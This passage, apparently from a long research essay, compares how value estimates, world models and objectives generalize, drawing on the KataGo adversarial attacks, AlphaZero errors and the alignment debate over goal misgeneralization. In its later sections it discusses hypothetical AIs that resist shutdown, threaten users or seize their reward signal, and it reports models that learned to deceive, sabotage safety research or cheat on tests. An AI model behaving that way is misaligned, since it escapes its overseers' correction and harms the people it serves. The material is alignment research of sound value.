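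where δ_j bounds the error of fitting each update and ε is the error at the untrained last state. At γ = 0.99, the last state's error counts for 95 percent of its size after 5 steps, 53 percent after 64 and 0.6 percent after 512. Long rollouts can also stop the feedback that makes values explode. Suppose a network always gives the last state twice the value of the first, and there are no rewards. The target for the first state is then 2γ^H times its current value, which makes the value grow when H is below 69 and shrink from there on.

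The bound measures error relative to the model's own rewards and transitions, so it doesn't account for errors in the model itself. To keep those errors small, Ni and colleagues train 100 models and end a rollout when their predictions differ too much. They also normalize the signals inside each network, which limits how far one step can move the predicted state. Without this normalization, predictions on one HalfCheetah dataset diverged after about 10 steps. Their agent, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty. It uses memory to work out during an episode which model best fits the real environment.

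The cutoff is a percentile of the disagreement on recorded data. At the most permissive setting, the maximum, rollouts commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps. Lower cutoffs end them sooner, with these average scores:

| Cutoff (percentile) | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 99.9 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 35.8 |
| 99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| 90 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 32.7 |

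When scores collapsed, the value estimates were far too high. This independently supports the edge-of-reach explanation. The evidence comes from learned models, so a penalty switched off by a perfect simulator cannot explain the collapse. The size of the effect is less certain because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for the longest rollouts, and agents with shorter rollouts might have done better with different settings.

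Agents that use long rollouts can still need a penalty. On Hopper medium, one of the datasets where MOBILE collapsed, NEUBAY scored only 54.2, and adding a penalty raised this to 105.8. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use even longer rollouts that continue to the end of the episode, citing the edge-of-reach problem as one reason. Their model predicts several steps ahead directly from one state, so it feeds its own predictions back less often. They keep an uncertainty penalty, and report that other models do worse in rollouts of this length because errors accumulate. According to Ni and colleagues, ADM-v2 gained most from long rollouts when the penalty was strong, and very long rollouts could hurt performance when it was light.

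Other recent methods are also designed to look further ahead with fewer repeated predictions. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions at once, which allows imagined rollouts of more than 100 steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) directly samples a state n steps ahead, but caps n because very large values make learning unstable.

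AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, is the exception in NEUBAY's results. Shorter rollouts lowered the score there by at most about 10 points, so overestimation at the end of a rollout can't be the main obstacle. Ni and colleagues point to recordings that cover few situations, rare rewards, and the robot's frequent contact with its surroundings, which makes the dynamics hard to learn. Adding even a small uncertainty penalty reduced the average score from 43.2 to 5.0.

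## What do agents that know the exact rules get wrong?

Giving an offline agent the true dynamics also removes its safeguards, which makes its collapse harder to interpret. AlphaZero-style agents don't have this problem because they train and play with the exact rules. Their blunders must come from the value network, the policy prior or too little search.

We can study agents that know the exact rules to see how badly a value estimate generalizes. But because their model of the rules can't fail, we can't tell from them whether a learned transition model would have failed sooner than the value estimate in the same positions.

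### How a wrong value survives the search

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by playing against itself. Each visit of its tree search adds about one position to the tree. On KataGo's turns, the search follows nearly the same rule as MuZero's, choosing the move with the highest sum of average value and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits. The value network supplies the values, except for finished games, where the search uses the true result. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the bonus and chooses the move with the lowest score. After the search, KataGo tends to play the move with the most visits.

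Suppose a move lets the opponent capture a large group by force, but the value network gives KataGo a 99 percent chance of winning in every position until the stones leave the board. As long as all moves look equally good, the rule divides the visits roughly in proportion to the prior. If each of the opponent's correct moves has a prior of 10 percent, a capture that needs two of them gets about 1 visit in 100, and one that needs four gets about 1 in 10,000. Even after the search finds the capture, the average value falls slowly. After 10,000 estimates of 0.99, it takes 1,000 visits with a result of 0 to lower the average to 0.9. At KataGo's own turns, the search favors the move that looks best, so it also has to refute every delaying reply that the network rates highly.

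In this example, KataGo blunders only if both networks are wrong. If the values were exact, a single visit to the losing move would show that it loses. If the prior were perfect, the search would spend nearly all its visits on a move that saves the group, since the values don't favor any other move.

### The attack

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's network was much smaller and started from random weights. It learned only from its own moves. During search, it simulated KataGo's replies using KataGo's policy network, which it could query but not inspect. As the adversary improved, it faced stronger versions of KataGo and then versions that searched more.

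Their first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by inducing KataGo to pass at the wrong moment. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent after its final move, but KataGo won only 1.2 percent of the games. The adversary's value network predicted these results almost exactly, so a neural network can judge such positions correctly if it trains on them. The attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 search visits per move.

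Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. This *cyclic adversary* won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where they estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, and it ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server.

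A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a typical game, the adversary places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyze, KataGo's estimated chance of winning exceeded 90 percent before move 10. The adversary started its small group on move 20 and began surrounding the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a beginner might find.

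For most of a game that KataGo loses to the adversary, its value network typically predicts a win with more than 99 percent confidence. The prediction often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's predictions are less confident and change much more slowly.

A value estimate predicts the results of a particular policy, and KataGo's predicts the results of games against itself. Later training suggests that its estimates for cyclic positions were wrong even by that standard. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from cyclic positions, and this taught it to beat the original adversary. If two copies of KataGo had both overlooked the capture, the results would have confirmed the old values, and self-play could not have corrected them.

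### Longer searches and other programs

The cyclic adversary won 82 percent of games when KataGo used 1 million visits per move and 72 percent when it used 10 million. At 10 million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Each result comes from only 50 games, so the difference between them could be chance, but the decline from 97.3 percent is clear.

Part of the decline may have another cause, because the adversary's search assumed that KataGo played without searching. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position it could still have won in each, and repeated the search there with larger budgets. At 500,000 visits, KataGo's top choice was correct in eight of the ten positions. But in five positions from games lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

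The adversary had learned to set longer traps. The capture came on average 6.4 moves after the last chance to prevent it when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 moves after when KataGo used 10 million visits. Two more moves can make a refutation many times harder to find, as in the calculation above.

The same adversary also beat two other superhuman programs without training against them, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits without computer help. Other players have used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

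A KataGo developer suggests in a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go* that KataGo makes these errors because it has too little data on ring-shaped groups, which are rare in self-play. What it learns about other large groups doesn't carry over well enough. The positions are legal but off-distribution. The adversary was trained to find KataGo's worst errors, much as a planner selects overestimated plans, so the positions are not a random sample of unfamiliar ones. Its win rates are therefore weak evidence of how often KataGo errs in ordinary play.

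### Defenses

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first was training on cyclic positions, which KataGo's developers had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods and combines the results, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly.

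The first two defenses worked well against the adversaries used in training, but new or retrained adversaries beat all three. The first row below comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Defended program | New adversary's method | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more of them | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
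| The same | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on positions from both of the attacks above | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the sixth row won only 4 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the cyclic adversary in the second row won 27 percent of its games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues note that KataGo quickly learns to beat any fixed adversary. But rings vary in size, position and contents, and training on some variants didn't prepare KataGo for others, although a human finds them about equally easy to handle.

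The transformer result is evidence against one explanation of the weakness, which is that convolutional networks learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

Self-play can't be the only cause, because a network trained without it had the same weakness. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong amateurs, then tested them against the existing cyclic adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70.4 percent of games against a convolutional network, but in only 23.9 percent against a network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Rings may be too rare in both amateur and self-play games. The network with transformer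 layers also predicted more accurately which player would own each point at the end of the game, so it seems to have judged the positions better. But Wu and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it, and the other defenses failed when tested that way.

The gift attack in the table shows most directly that an agent can have the correct rule and still misjudge its consequences. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one stone in return, but the *superko* rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, blocks that capture. The search applies this rule exactly, and the network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. But according to the KataGo developer, the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the superko setting changes. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, so training did little to teach the network to account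 for it. Additional search fixes this error more easily than the cyclic one because the refutation is only two or three moves deep.

None of these experiments replaced KataGo's values or its prior with correct ones, so they can't show how much each contributed to its losses. To compare either with a learned transition model, one could train an adversary against a Go version of MuZero, then replay the positions MuZero lost with the real rules in place of its learned model.

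### Errors that need no adversary

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) trained AlphaZero to play perfectly at tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check every legal position, then compared its value estimates with the true results. A loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1, so the squared error of an estimate is between 0 and 4. It exceeded 3 in about 4 percent of positions, where the network confidently predicted a loss in a won position or the reverse. Errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. The average generalization error was 1.44, whereas predicting a draw everywhere would give an error of at most 1.

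The agent still played perfectly because its search and policy prior kept it away from these positions or corrected the values. A version trained on games that started from random positions made no errors this large, so the original network was big enough to learn the right values but lacked the data.

In some positions the policy network chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues measured such disagreement by turning the values into a second policy and calculating how far it diverged from the first. The second policy gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the estimated value of the next position. This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because even exact values produce a policy that often picks losing moves. If one of seven moves in Connect Four wins and the other six lose, exact values give the winning move a probability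 of only 55 percent, so a policy that always plays it has a divergence of 0.59. AlphaZero's average divergence in the Connect Four positions they examined was 0.975. The version trained from random positions also scored badly, even though its values were nearly perfect.

Grupen and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's errors in Connect Four and a larger version of tic-tac-toe by forcing it to play the moves it rated lowest. They found more than 50,000 badly misjudged endgame positions in Connect Four and more than 10,000 in the other game. The average errors, 2.36 and 2.63, are high partly because the researchers kept only positions with an error above 1. Still, the search shows that AlphaZero's normal play had avoided many positions it misjudges.

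Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modeled on AlphaZero, sometimes makes the opposite mistake. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, compare its prior and value estimates in positions with one clearly winning move. In each of these three, the prior favored another move:

| Position | Prior: favored move, winning move | Estimated chance of winning: favored move, winning move | Search needed |
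|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmate in two moves | 61%, 16% | 36%, 79% | 15 positions |
| Pawn endgame that imitates the game of Nim | 50%, 21% | 18%, 90% | A few positions |
| Checkmate in five moves | 36%, 17% | 64.5%, 63.5% | Not found after more than 1 million |

In the first two positions, the value network rated the winning move much higher, and the search soon corrected the prior. In the third, the values barely guided the search. The winning first move had a substantial prior, so the search surely tried it but must have missed the continuation. A traditional chess program, which checks moves more systematically, would find this checkmate almost at once. Zhou and Riis chose these positions to illustrate weaknesses, so they don't show which network is usually better.

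Nim is harder for both networks. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move loses against perfect play if every column has an even number of ones, and can win otherwise. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two counters from the heap of 3.

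This calculation depends on *parity*, whether a count is odd or even, which neural networks find hard to learn because changing one digit reverses the answer. A player who sees only half of a Go board still has some idea of who is ahead, but a Nim player who can't see one heap can tell almost nothing about who is winning. Self-play makes parity even harder to learn because the early games are full of mistakes, which give many positions the wrong result as their training target. Zhou and Riis had earlier found that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network no better than guessing at parity.

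An AlphaZero-style agent trained on Nim became proficient only with fewer than 10 heaps. On larger boards, the value network often did no better than chance, the policy network gave the search no useful guidance, and changing the training settings hardly helped. The agent had the exact rules, which are trivial, so values can be hard to learn even when transitions are easy. But the agent also failed on the kind of positions it trained on, which makes Nim weaker evidence than Go about how values generalize.

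Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in every legal position. If a game of Nim starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the winning first move is to remove the heap of two. After that, each player can only remove one counter per turn. An agent can memorize the first move and win every game without learning parity, so its perfect record would not show whether its value estimates are accurate in other positions. For the same reason, KataGo's victories over professionals didn't expose its weakness.

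### Reasoning with a learned verifier

A language model that solves a math problem step by step also has exact transitions in a narrow sense. The state is the text so far, and each new step is added to it. In *verifier-guided search*, the language model proposes several next steps, a second model, the verifier, scores the partial solutions, and the search extends only the best. The verifier's score serves as a value estimate. Some verifiers predict whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, while others judge whether each step is correct.

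*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares verifier-guided search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes complete solutions without a verifier discarding any partway through. Guided search did better with few samples, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, for both kinds of verifier and on every benchmark and model tested. Letting the language model propose more candidate steps didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse. These flaws were more severe on difficult problems and on problems unlike the verifier's training data.

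Suppose the language model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, and one correct solution is enough. Repeated sampling then has a 56 percent chance of success after 16 attempts and a 96 percent chance after 64. But if the verifier always gives the correct approach a low score, guided search discards it every time, and more samples don't help. More candidates also give the search more chances to find a wrong step that the verifier overrates.

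If search does worse than repeated sampling with the same language model, the cause must be the verifier or the way the search uses the verifier's scores. The comparison doesn't show which. A search that kept some low-scoring solutions might close part of the gap with the same verifier, much as a broader prior would let KataGo find some of the moves it misses.

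## Why might world knowledge generalize further than objectives?

KataGo's blunders came from misjudging which moves win. Its objective, winning, was correct because the rules of Go decided every game it trained on. Many alignment researchers worry more about an agent that judges its situation correctly but competently pursues the wrong objective. They expect this failure because they believe world knowledge generalizes further than learned objectives do, though others expect the reverse.

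### Competence with the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent that was rewarded for reaching the coin runs past it.

In the corridor example, the exit door was green in training but is now red, and there is a green door at the dead end. An agent that walks straight to the green door can still find its way, so only its goal has failed to carry over, whereas an agent that wanders back and forth has lost its competence. In the training corridor, an agent that seeks green doors takes the same steps and collects the same rewards as one that seeks exits, so nobody could have told them apart.

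If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for passing through any green door, its behavior would match the reward exactly. Researchers call this mistake *reward misspecification*. Better generalization would only make the agent find green doors more reliably.

*Inner alignment* is a broader term for the problem of unintended goals. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes it as making sure models behave well for the right reasons, so that people can expect good behavior in situations they can't check.

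### The claim and its premises

The best-known version of the claim comes from a 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He expects that some AI system will eventually generalize far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, an event he calls the *sharp left turn*. He predicts that the system's skills will keep working but the good behavior its trainers saw will break down.

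He illustrates this with a fictional company that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, and it answers moral questions well. The company uses similar methods to train it against wishful thinking, so that it doesn't convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. After the sharp left turn, the training against wishful thinking still works, but the training to accept removal doesn't.

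The claim is easy to misread as saying that honesty works in fewer environments than arithmetic does. It's really a claim about training. Feedback on varied tasks tends to produce general skills, but it doesn't tend to produce the objective that the trainers intended. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The world keeps correcting false beliefs.
2. All data come from one consistent reality, so different tasks teach the same general skills.
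3. Many different objectives earn the same reward in training.
4. Nothing in deployment corrects a wrong objective.

Soares combines the second and third premises by describing general skills as an *attractor well*. Training slides into the well from many starting points, but the well doesn't determine what the system uses its skills for.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from Goodfire AI, develops the second premise. If a developer accidentally trains a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, the model still learns something useful. Objectives aren't robust to mistakes in this way. If the people who rate a model's answers reward agreeableness more than sincerity, training favors an agreeable model. This is reward misspecification, and the essay acknowledges that training already selects for the wrong thing in this way on familiar data.

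For the first and fourth premises, the essay compares two flaws. One model has learned to calculate logarithms, but also to expect that the answer starts with a 2. When it uses a wrong answer in a program that simulates a bridge, the program gives bad results, and the model can look for the error. Another model has learned a desire to be nice, but also a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but no failed program would show that the desire is wrong, so whether the model tries to remove it depends on its other desires.

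The third premise can't support the claim alone, because many transition models also fit the same data, as when an agent in the corridor only ever steps right. The transition model's advantage must come from richer data. With a color image of 64 × 64 pixels, it has to predict 12,288 numbers at each step, while the reward predictor has to predict only one. Many of the pixels are redundant, but together they still capture differences that the rewards can omit.

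The first premise also has limits, because the world corrects a belief only if the agent acts on it, observes the result and learns from it. Offline agents never do this, and other agents don't do it in places they avoid. A language model with fixed weights can still detect a contradiction while it reasons, as in the logarithm example, but its weights don't retain the correction.

Soares adds that greater skill will undermine some of the trained behavior. An AI that is shut down can't achieve most objectives, so a more capable AI has more reason to resist a trained habit of accepting shutdown. This step requires the AI to plan around its own survival, which is a stronger assumption than the four premises make.

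### How good is the evolution analogy?

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these drives helped spread their genes. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. The Goodfire essay contrasts this with a flaw that people do try to correct. Adrenaline helps against a tiger but hurts in a math test, and students learn to calm themselves because they want to do well.

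The analogy rests on a single case, and Soares grants that humans, unlike evolution, can foresee problems and adjust their methods. Critics dispute the example because humans have been very successful at spreading their genes. Some also suggest that alignment has its own attractor, *empowerment*, in which an AI might come to value increasing the options of others. But an AI can just as well seek options for itself, and even a proponent of this idea considers selfish empowerment the more plausible attractor.

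Another objection is that language models have so far gained new abilities, such as translation, without breaking the alignment methods developers use. Soares expected this and doesn't count it as evidence against him, because his prediction is about a much larger jump in ability. He admits that skeptics will therefore probably remain skeptical until it is too late. Either a better technical understanding of intelligence or systems that pass important thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn could change his mind. His prediction is hard to test on current systems, but the premises behind it are easier to examine.

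### The version for model-based agents

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies AI designs modeled on the brain, argues that an agent's world model keeps learning from observation, while its value function learns only from reward. In a new environment, every step gives the world model a training target, whether or not the designers anticipated that environment. The value function learns there only if a reward signal still operates.

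After its designers switch off the reward signal, the agent that seeks green doors still improves its transition model each time it walks through the new corridor. The model soon predicts correctly that the green door leads to a dead end. But if the agent's learned reward predictor still assigns a reward of 1 to green doors, the agent has no reason to go elsewhere, and the better transition model only helps it reach the wrong door faster.

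If the reward signal still works, the agent receives 0 at the green door and lowers its estimate of the door's value. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.5 after one visit and to 0.125 after three. The fourth premise is therefore false for an agent that keeps learning from correct rewards.

Byrnes makes the same distinction with a hypothetical AI that forces its user to exercise under threat of death. If the AI keeps getting reward for this, the reward function is wrong. If the reward stops, temporal-difference learning corrects the value function and the AI releases the user. But the correction comes only after the AI has threatened someone, and some mistakes can't be undone. Byrnes also expects a sufficiently capable AI to seize control of the reward signal and defend it, which would end the correction.

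### Is judging easier than acting?

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite. He treats alignment largely as the ability to judge outcomes, which he thinks is easy to learn and therefore generalizes further than the ability to bring them about. As evidence, he points out that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models whose behavior they score. Supporters of his view add that checking whether an outcome satisfies our values is often easier than achieving it, and that data about human values are comparatively easy to learn from.

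Mathematics has many examples of such a gap. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a reasonable time. Checking a proposed answer is easy because multiplication defines exactly what counts as correct, whereas a model learning human values also has to learn what counts as correct.

A judge may also do well on ordinary outcomes but badly on those an optimizer selects, as the frozen Atari reward model did. The small size of reward models is also ambiguous evidence. A small network can work well on top of a large one because the large one has already learned the relevant concepts, but the small network may still use the wrong ones.

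A model can also judge well without acting on its judgment. Soares warns against taking comfort in language models that answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, because humans can understand evolution's criterion without adopting it. To be aligned in his sense, a model has to use its correct judgments when it chooses what to do.

The two sides are partly comparing different parts of the agent. Byrnes compares the transition model with the value estimate, while Millidge compares something like the reward predictor with the whole process of acting successfully, which in a model-based agent also includes the policy and the search. Both could be right if knowledge of the world generalizes furthest, judgment of outcomes less far, and successful action least.

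### Objectives built from learned concepts

Optimists can also argue that good objectives generalize through the world model, just as skills do. A good objective refers to things in the world, such as people or exits, so it must use the world model's concepts. When the model's concept of an exit improves, an objective that refers to exits should improve with it.

This works only if training has attached the objective to the right concept. Suppose the world model describes each door by two numbers. The first, e, is 1 for an exit and 0 otherwise. The second, g, is 2 for a green door and 0 otherwise, because color stands out strongly in the images. The reward predictor computes

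r̂ = w_e · e + w_g · g

In training, every exit is green and gives a reward of 1, and no other door is green or gives a reward. Any weights with w_e + 2w_g = 1 therefore predict every reward exactly. Ordinary gradient descent from zero changes the weights in the same 1:2 ratio as the inputs and settles at w_e = 0.2 and w_g = 0.4. In the new corridor, the red exit gets a predicted reward of 0.2 and the green dead end gets 0.8. The agent goes to the dead end even though its world model correctly represents which door is the exit.

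A single red exit in the training data would solve this problem, because only w_e = 1 and w_g = 0 fits both cases. Designers can therefore fix an underdetermined objective by adding the right data, but they have to know which distinctions to include. They can list these distinctions for a corridor, but for a concept such as human welfare, they may not know which ones will matter until an AI encounters a situation where the concept's possible meanings conflict.

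An improving world model can also split a concept that the agent's objective depends on. If the agent discovers that some exits lead outside and others into another maze, its objective doesn't specify which kind to seek. Optimists reply that any competent agent has to handle such changes anyway, because they also make its stored value estimates obsolete. This gives the agent a reason to keep its objective usable, but it may settle on a different version from the one its designers would choose.

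The disagreement is then over whether developers can find the right concept inside a trained model and connect the objective to it. A better world model makes this possible in principle, but pessimists doubt that developers will understand the model well enough, and soon enough, to do it.

### Two analogies with humans

In a 2025 review of the debate, Byrnes matched each of the two claims to a different human case. In the first, evolution produced humans, whose abilities came to extend far beyond the ancestral environment while their desires stopped serving reproduction. In the second, modern humans gain access to a new technology. Someone who gets their first telephone knows at once which relatives to call but has to learn how to use the phone, so the goals carry over sooner than the skills.

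The cases use different standards of alignment. The first compares human desires with the criterion of the process that created them, while the second compares a person's behavior with that person's own goals. An AI with an unintended goal would also meet the second standard, since it would use every new tool it received to pursue that goal. The telephone example shows that goals can remain stable in new situations, but this stability is desirable only if the AI has the right goals to begin with.

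Byrnes also gives the optimists' answer to the evolution case. Evolution couldn't look inside a brain or supervise a person's learning as it happened. Developers can inspect an AI and intervene during training, so they could try to shape its explicit motives instead of relying on reward alone.

One reply to the review explains the two cases by what the goals refer to. Genes can hold only limited information, so evolution had to tie human drives to simple sensations such as taste. Thoughtful adults express many of their goals in concepts, which apply more widely than sensations. The reply suggests that developers let an AI learn a concept such as human flourishing and then connect its value system directly to that concept. It still calls it very unlikely that an AI will end up with good goals without this kind of deliberate effort.

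Byrnes is also wary of having the AI predict a plan's results and humans judge them. An AI with a new and superhuman understanding of the world would have to decide which results to mention and which comparisons to draw. Those choices depend on its values, so the humans might be judging a description that already reflects the AI's values. This weakens the argument that judging is easy, at least for plans that people can't understand on their own.

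### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models provide direct evidence of how trained dispositions generalize. In *emergent misalignment*, bad behavior spreads from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) cites 2025 work on this by Betley and coworkers and by two other groups. In that work, models that had learned a narrow form of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, also began to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research.

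A possible explanation is that training strengthens a general character trait the model can already represent. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with researcher Owain Evans, describes *persona vectors*, which are internal representations of traits such as sycophancy and maliciousness. Researchers find them by comparing a model's internal activity with and without the trait, and can then use them to strengthen or weaken it. Traits can also pass to a cheaper model that trains on the first model's outputs. Removing the visibly bad outputs may not prevent this, because a trait can survive in subtler patterns.

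Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behavior spreads in the same way. They described 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks, and had a language model write realistic conversations in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They used reinforcement learning to train one model on a mixture of 5 percent these conversations and 95 percent standard data, and a comparison model on standard data alone with the same amount of computation.

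The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that were independent of the new data, and its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

A stricter test limited the 5 percent to conversations about health and measured behavior in other areas. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. On programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a general test of misalignment, it rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could easily be chance.

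The conversations alone didn't produce the improvement. Trained on the same conversations, the model improved significantly on 7 of 10 representative evaluations when rewarded for the beneficial traits, but on none when rewarded for general helpfulness. A modest amount of reward data can therefore affect behavior well outside the field it comes from, which is evidence against the idea that trained dispositions are always shallow.

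However, good behavior doesn't seem to be a single trait. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between alignment evaluations was only 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, but low enough that a model that does well on one evaluation may still do badly on another.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They compared the model that had received beneficial training with one that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

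| Evaluation | Before reinforcement learning | After training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behavior | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first model's scores fell by an average of 0.36 on the three broader evaluations and 0.33 on the two medical ones, so the harm was about as large outside medicine as within it. The second model also learned to give worse medical advice but avoided most of the spread to other areas. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the beneficial traits, since any extensive reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change.

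Both kinds of result fit the view that training attaches a model's behavior to broad concepts it already has. They also support the premise that the objective is a free parameter, because small amounts of data can push it in either direction. They are weaker evidence about values, because a model that only acts aligned under supervision could also score well on these evaluations. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out that trainers can fail to distinguish such a model from one with the right values.

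These experiments don't show whether knowledge generalizes further than dispositions, because none of them measured both under the same shift. A direct test would ask a model that has learned to give bad medical advice to grade medical advice written by others. If its grades stayed accurate while its own advice got worse, the training would have changed its disposition but left its knowledge intact. The test would then have to move both tasks step by step away from the training data to show which deteriorates sooner.

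## Do component failures support the alignment argument?

Some of the component experiments seem to support the claim that knowledge generalizes further than objectives. In the offline tests of Sims and colleagues, value estimates became wrong by many orders of magnitude while the learned model's rewards stayed close to the true ones. If a value estimate represents what an agent is trying to achieve and a transition model represents what the agent knows, then the objective failed before the knowledge did. But this inference depends on both identifications, and it assumes that the value estimate failed because it concerns the objective, not because values are harder to learn than transitions.

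### Two agents with the same value error

A value combines what earns a reward with a prediction of what will happen, so a mistake in either can make it wrong. In the corridor with a red door at the exit on the right and a green door at the dead end on the left, only the exit gives a reward, and the episode ends at either door. Two agents start in B with an exact transition model, look one step ahead and use γ = 0.9. Both assign values of 1 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.81 to C. The correct values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the two agents make identical errors.

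The two agents differ only in their reward predictors. One correctly predicts a reward of 1 at the red exit. It steps left from B because A looks better than C. In A it predicts no reward behind the green door, so it steps back to B and repeats this forever. The other agent predicts a reward of 1 at the green door and walks straight there. Both earn nothing, but only the second shows goal misgeneralization, because it competently pursues the wrong thing.

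Replacing the learned values with the true ones separates the two cases:

| | Correct reward predictor | Predictor that rewards green doors |
|---|---|---|
| Learned values | Goes back and forth between A and B | Goes to the green door |
| True values | Goes to the exit | Goes back and forth between B and C |

True values are enough to repair the first agent. They don't repair the second, whose values were exactly right for an agent that earns 1 at green doors. To express the difference, we can split the value error into two parts:

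V̂ − V_R = (V̂ − V_R̂) + (V_R̂ − V_R)

V̂ is the learned value. V_R is the value of the best policy under the true reward, and V_R̂ is the value of the best policy under the agent's own reward predictor, both with the true dynamics. The first bracket is a forecasting error, which is the only kind of error the first agent has. The second bracket is an error in the objective, which is the only kind the second agent has.

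The most striking failures of value estimates consist almost entirely of forecasting error. The rules of Go gave KataGo its true objective. The simulator also supplied true rewards when Hamrick and colleagues ran breadth-first search in it, and the offline agents predicted rewards accurately. All of these agents misjudged how to get reward, so their failures are evidence of ignorance and give almost no support to a claim about objectives.

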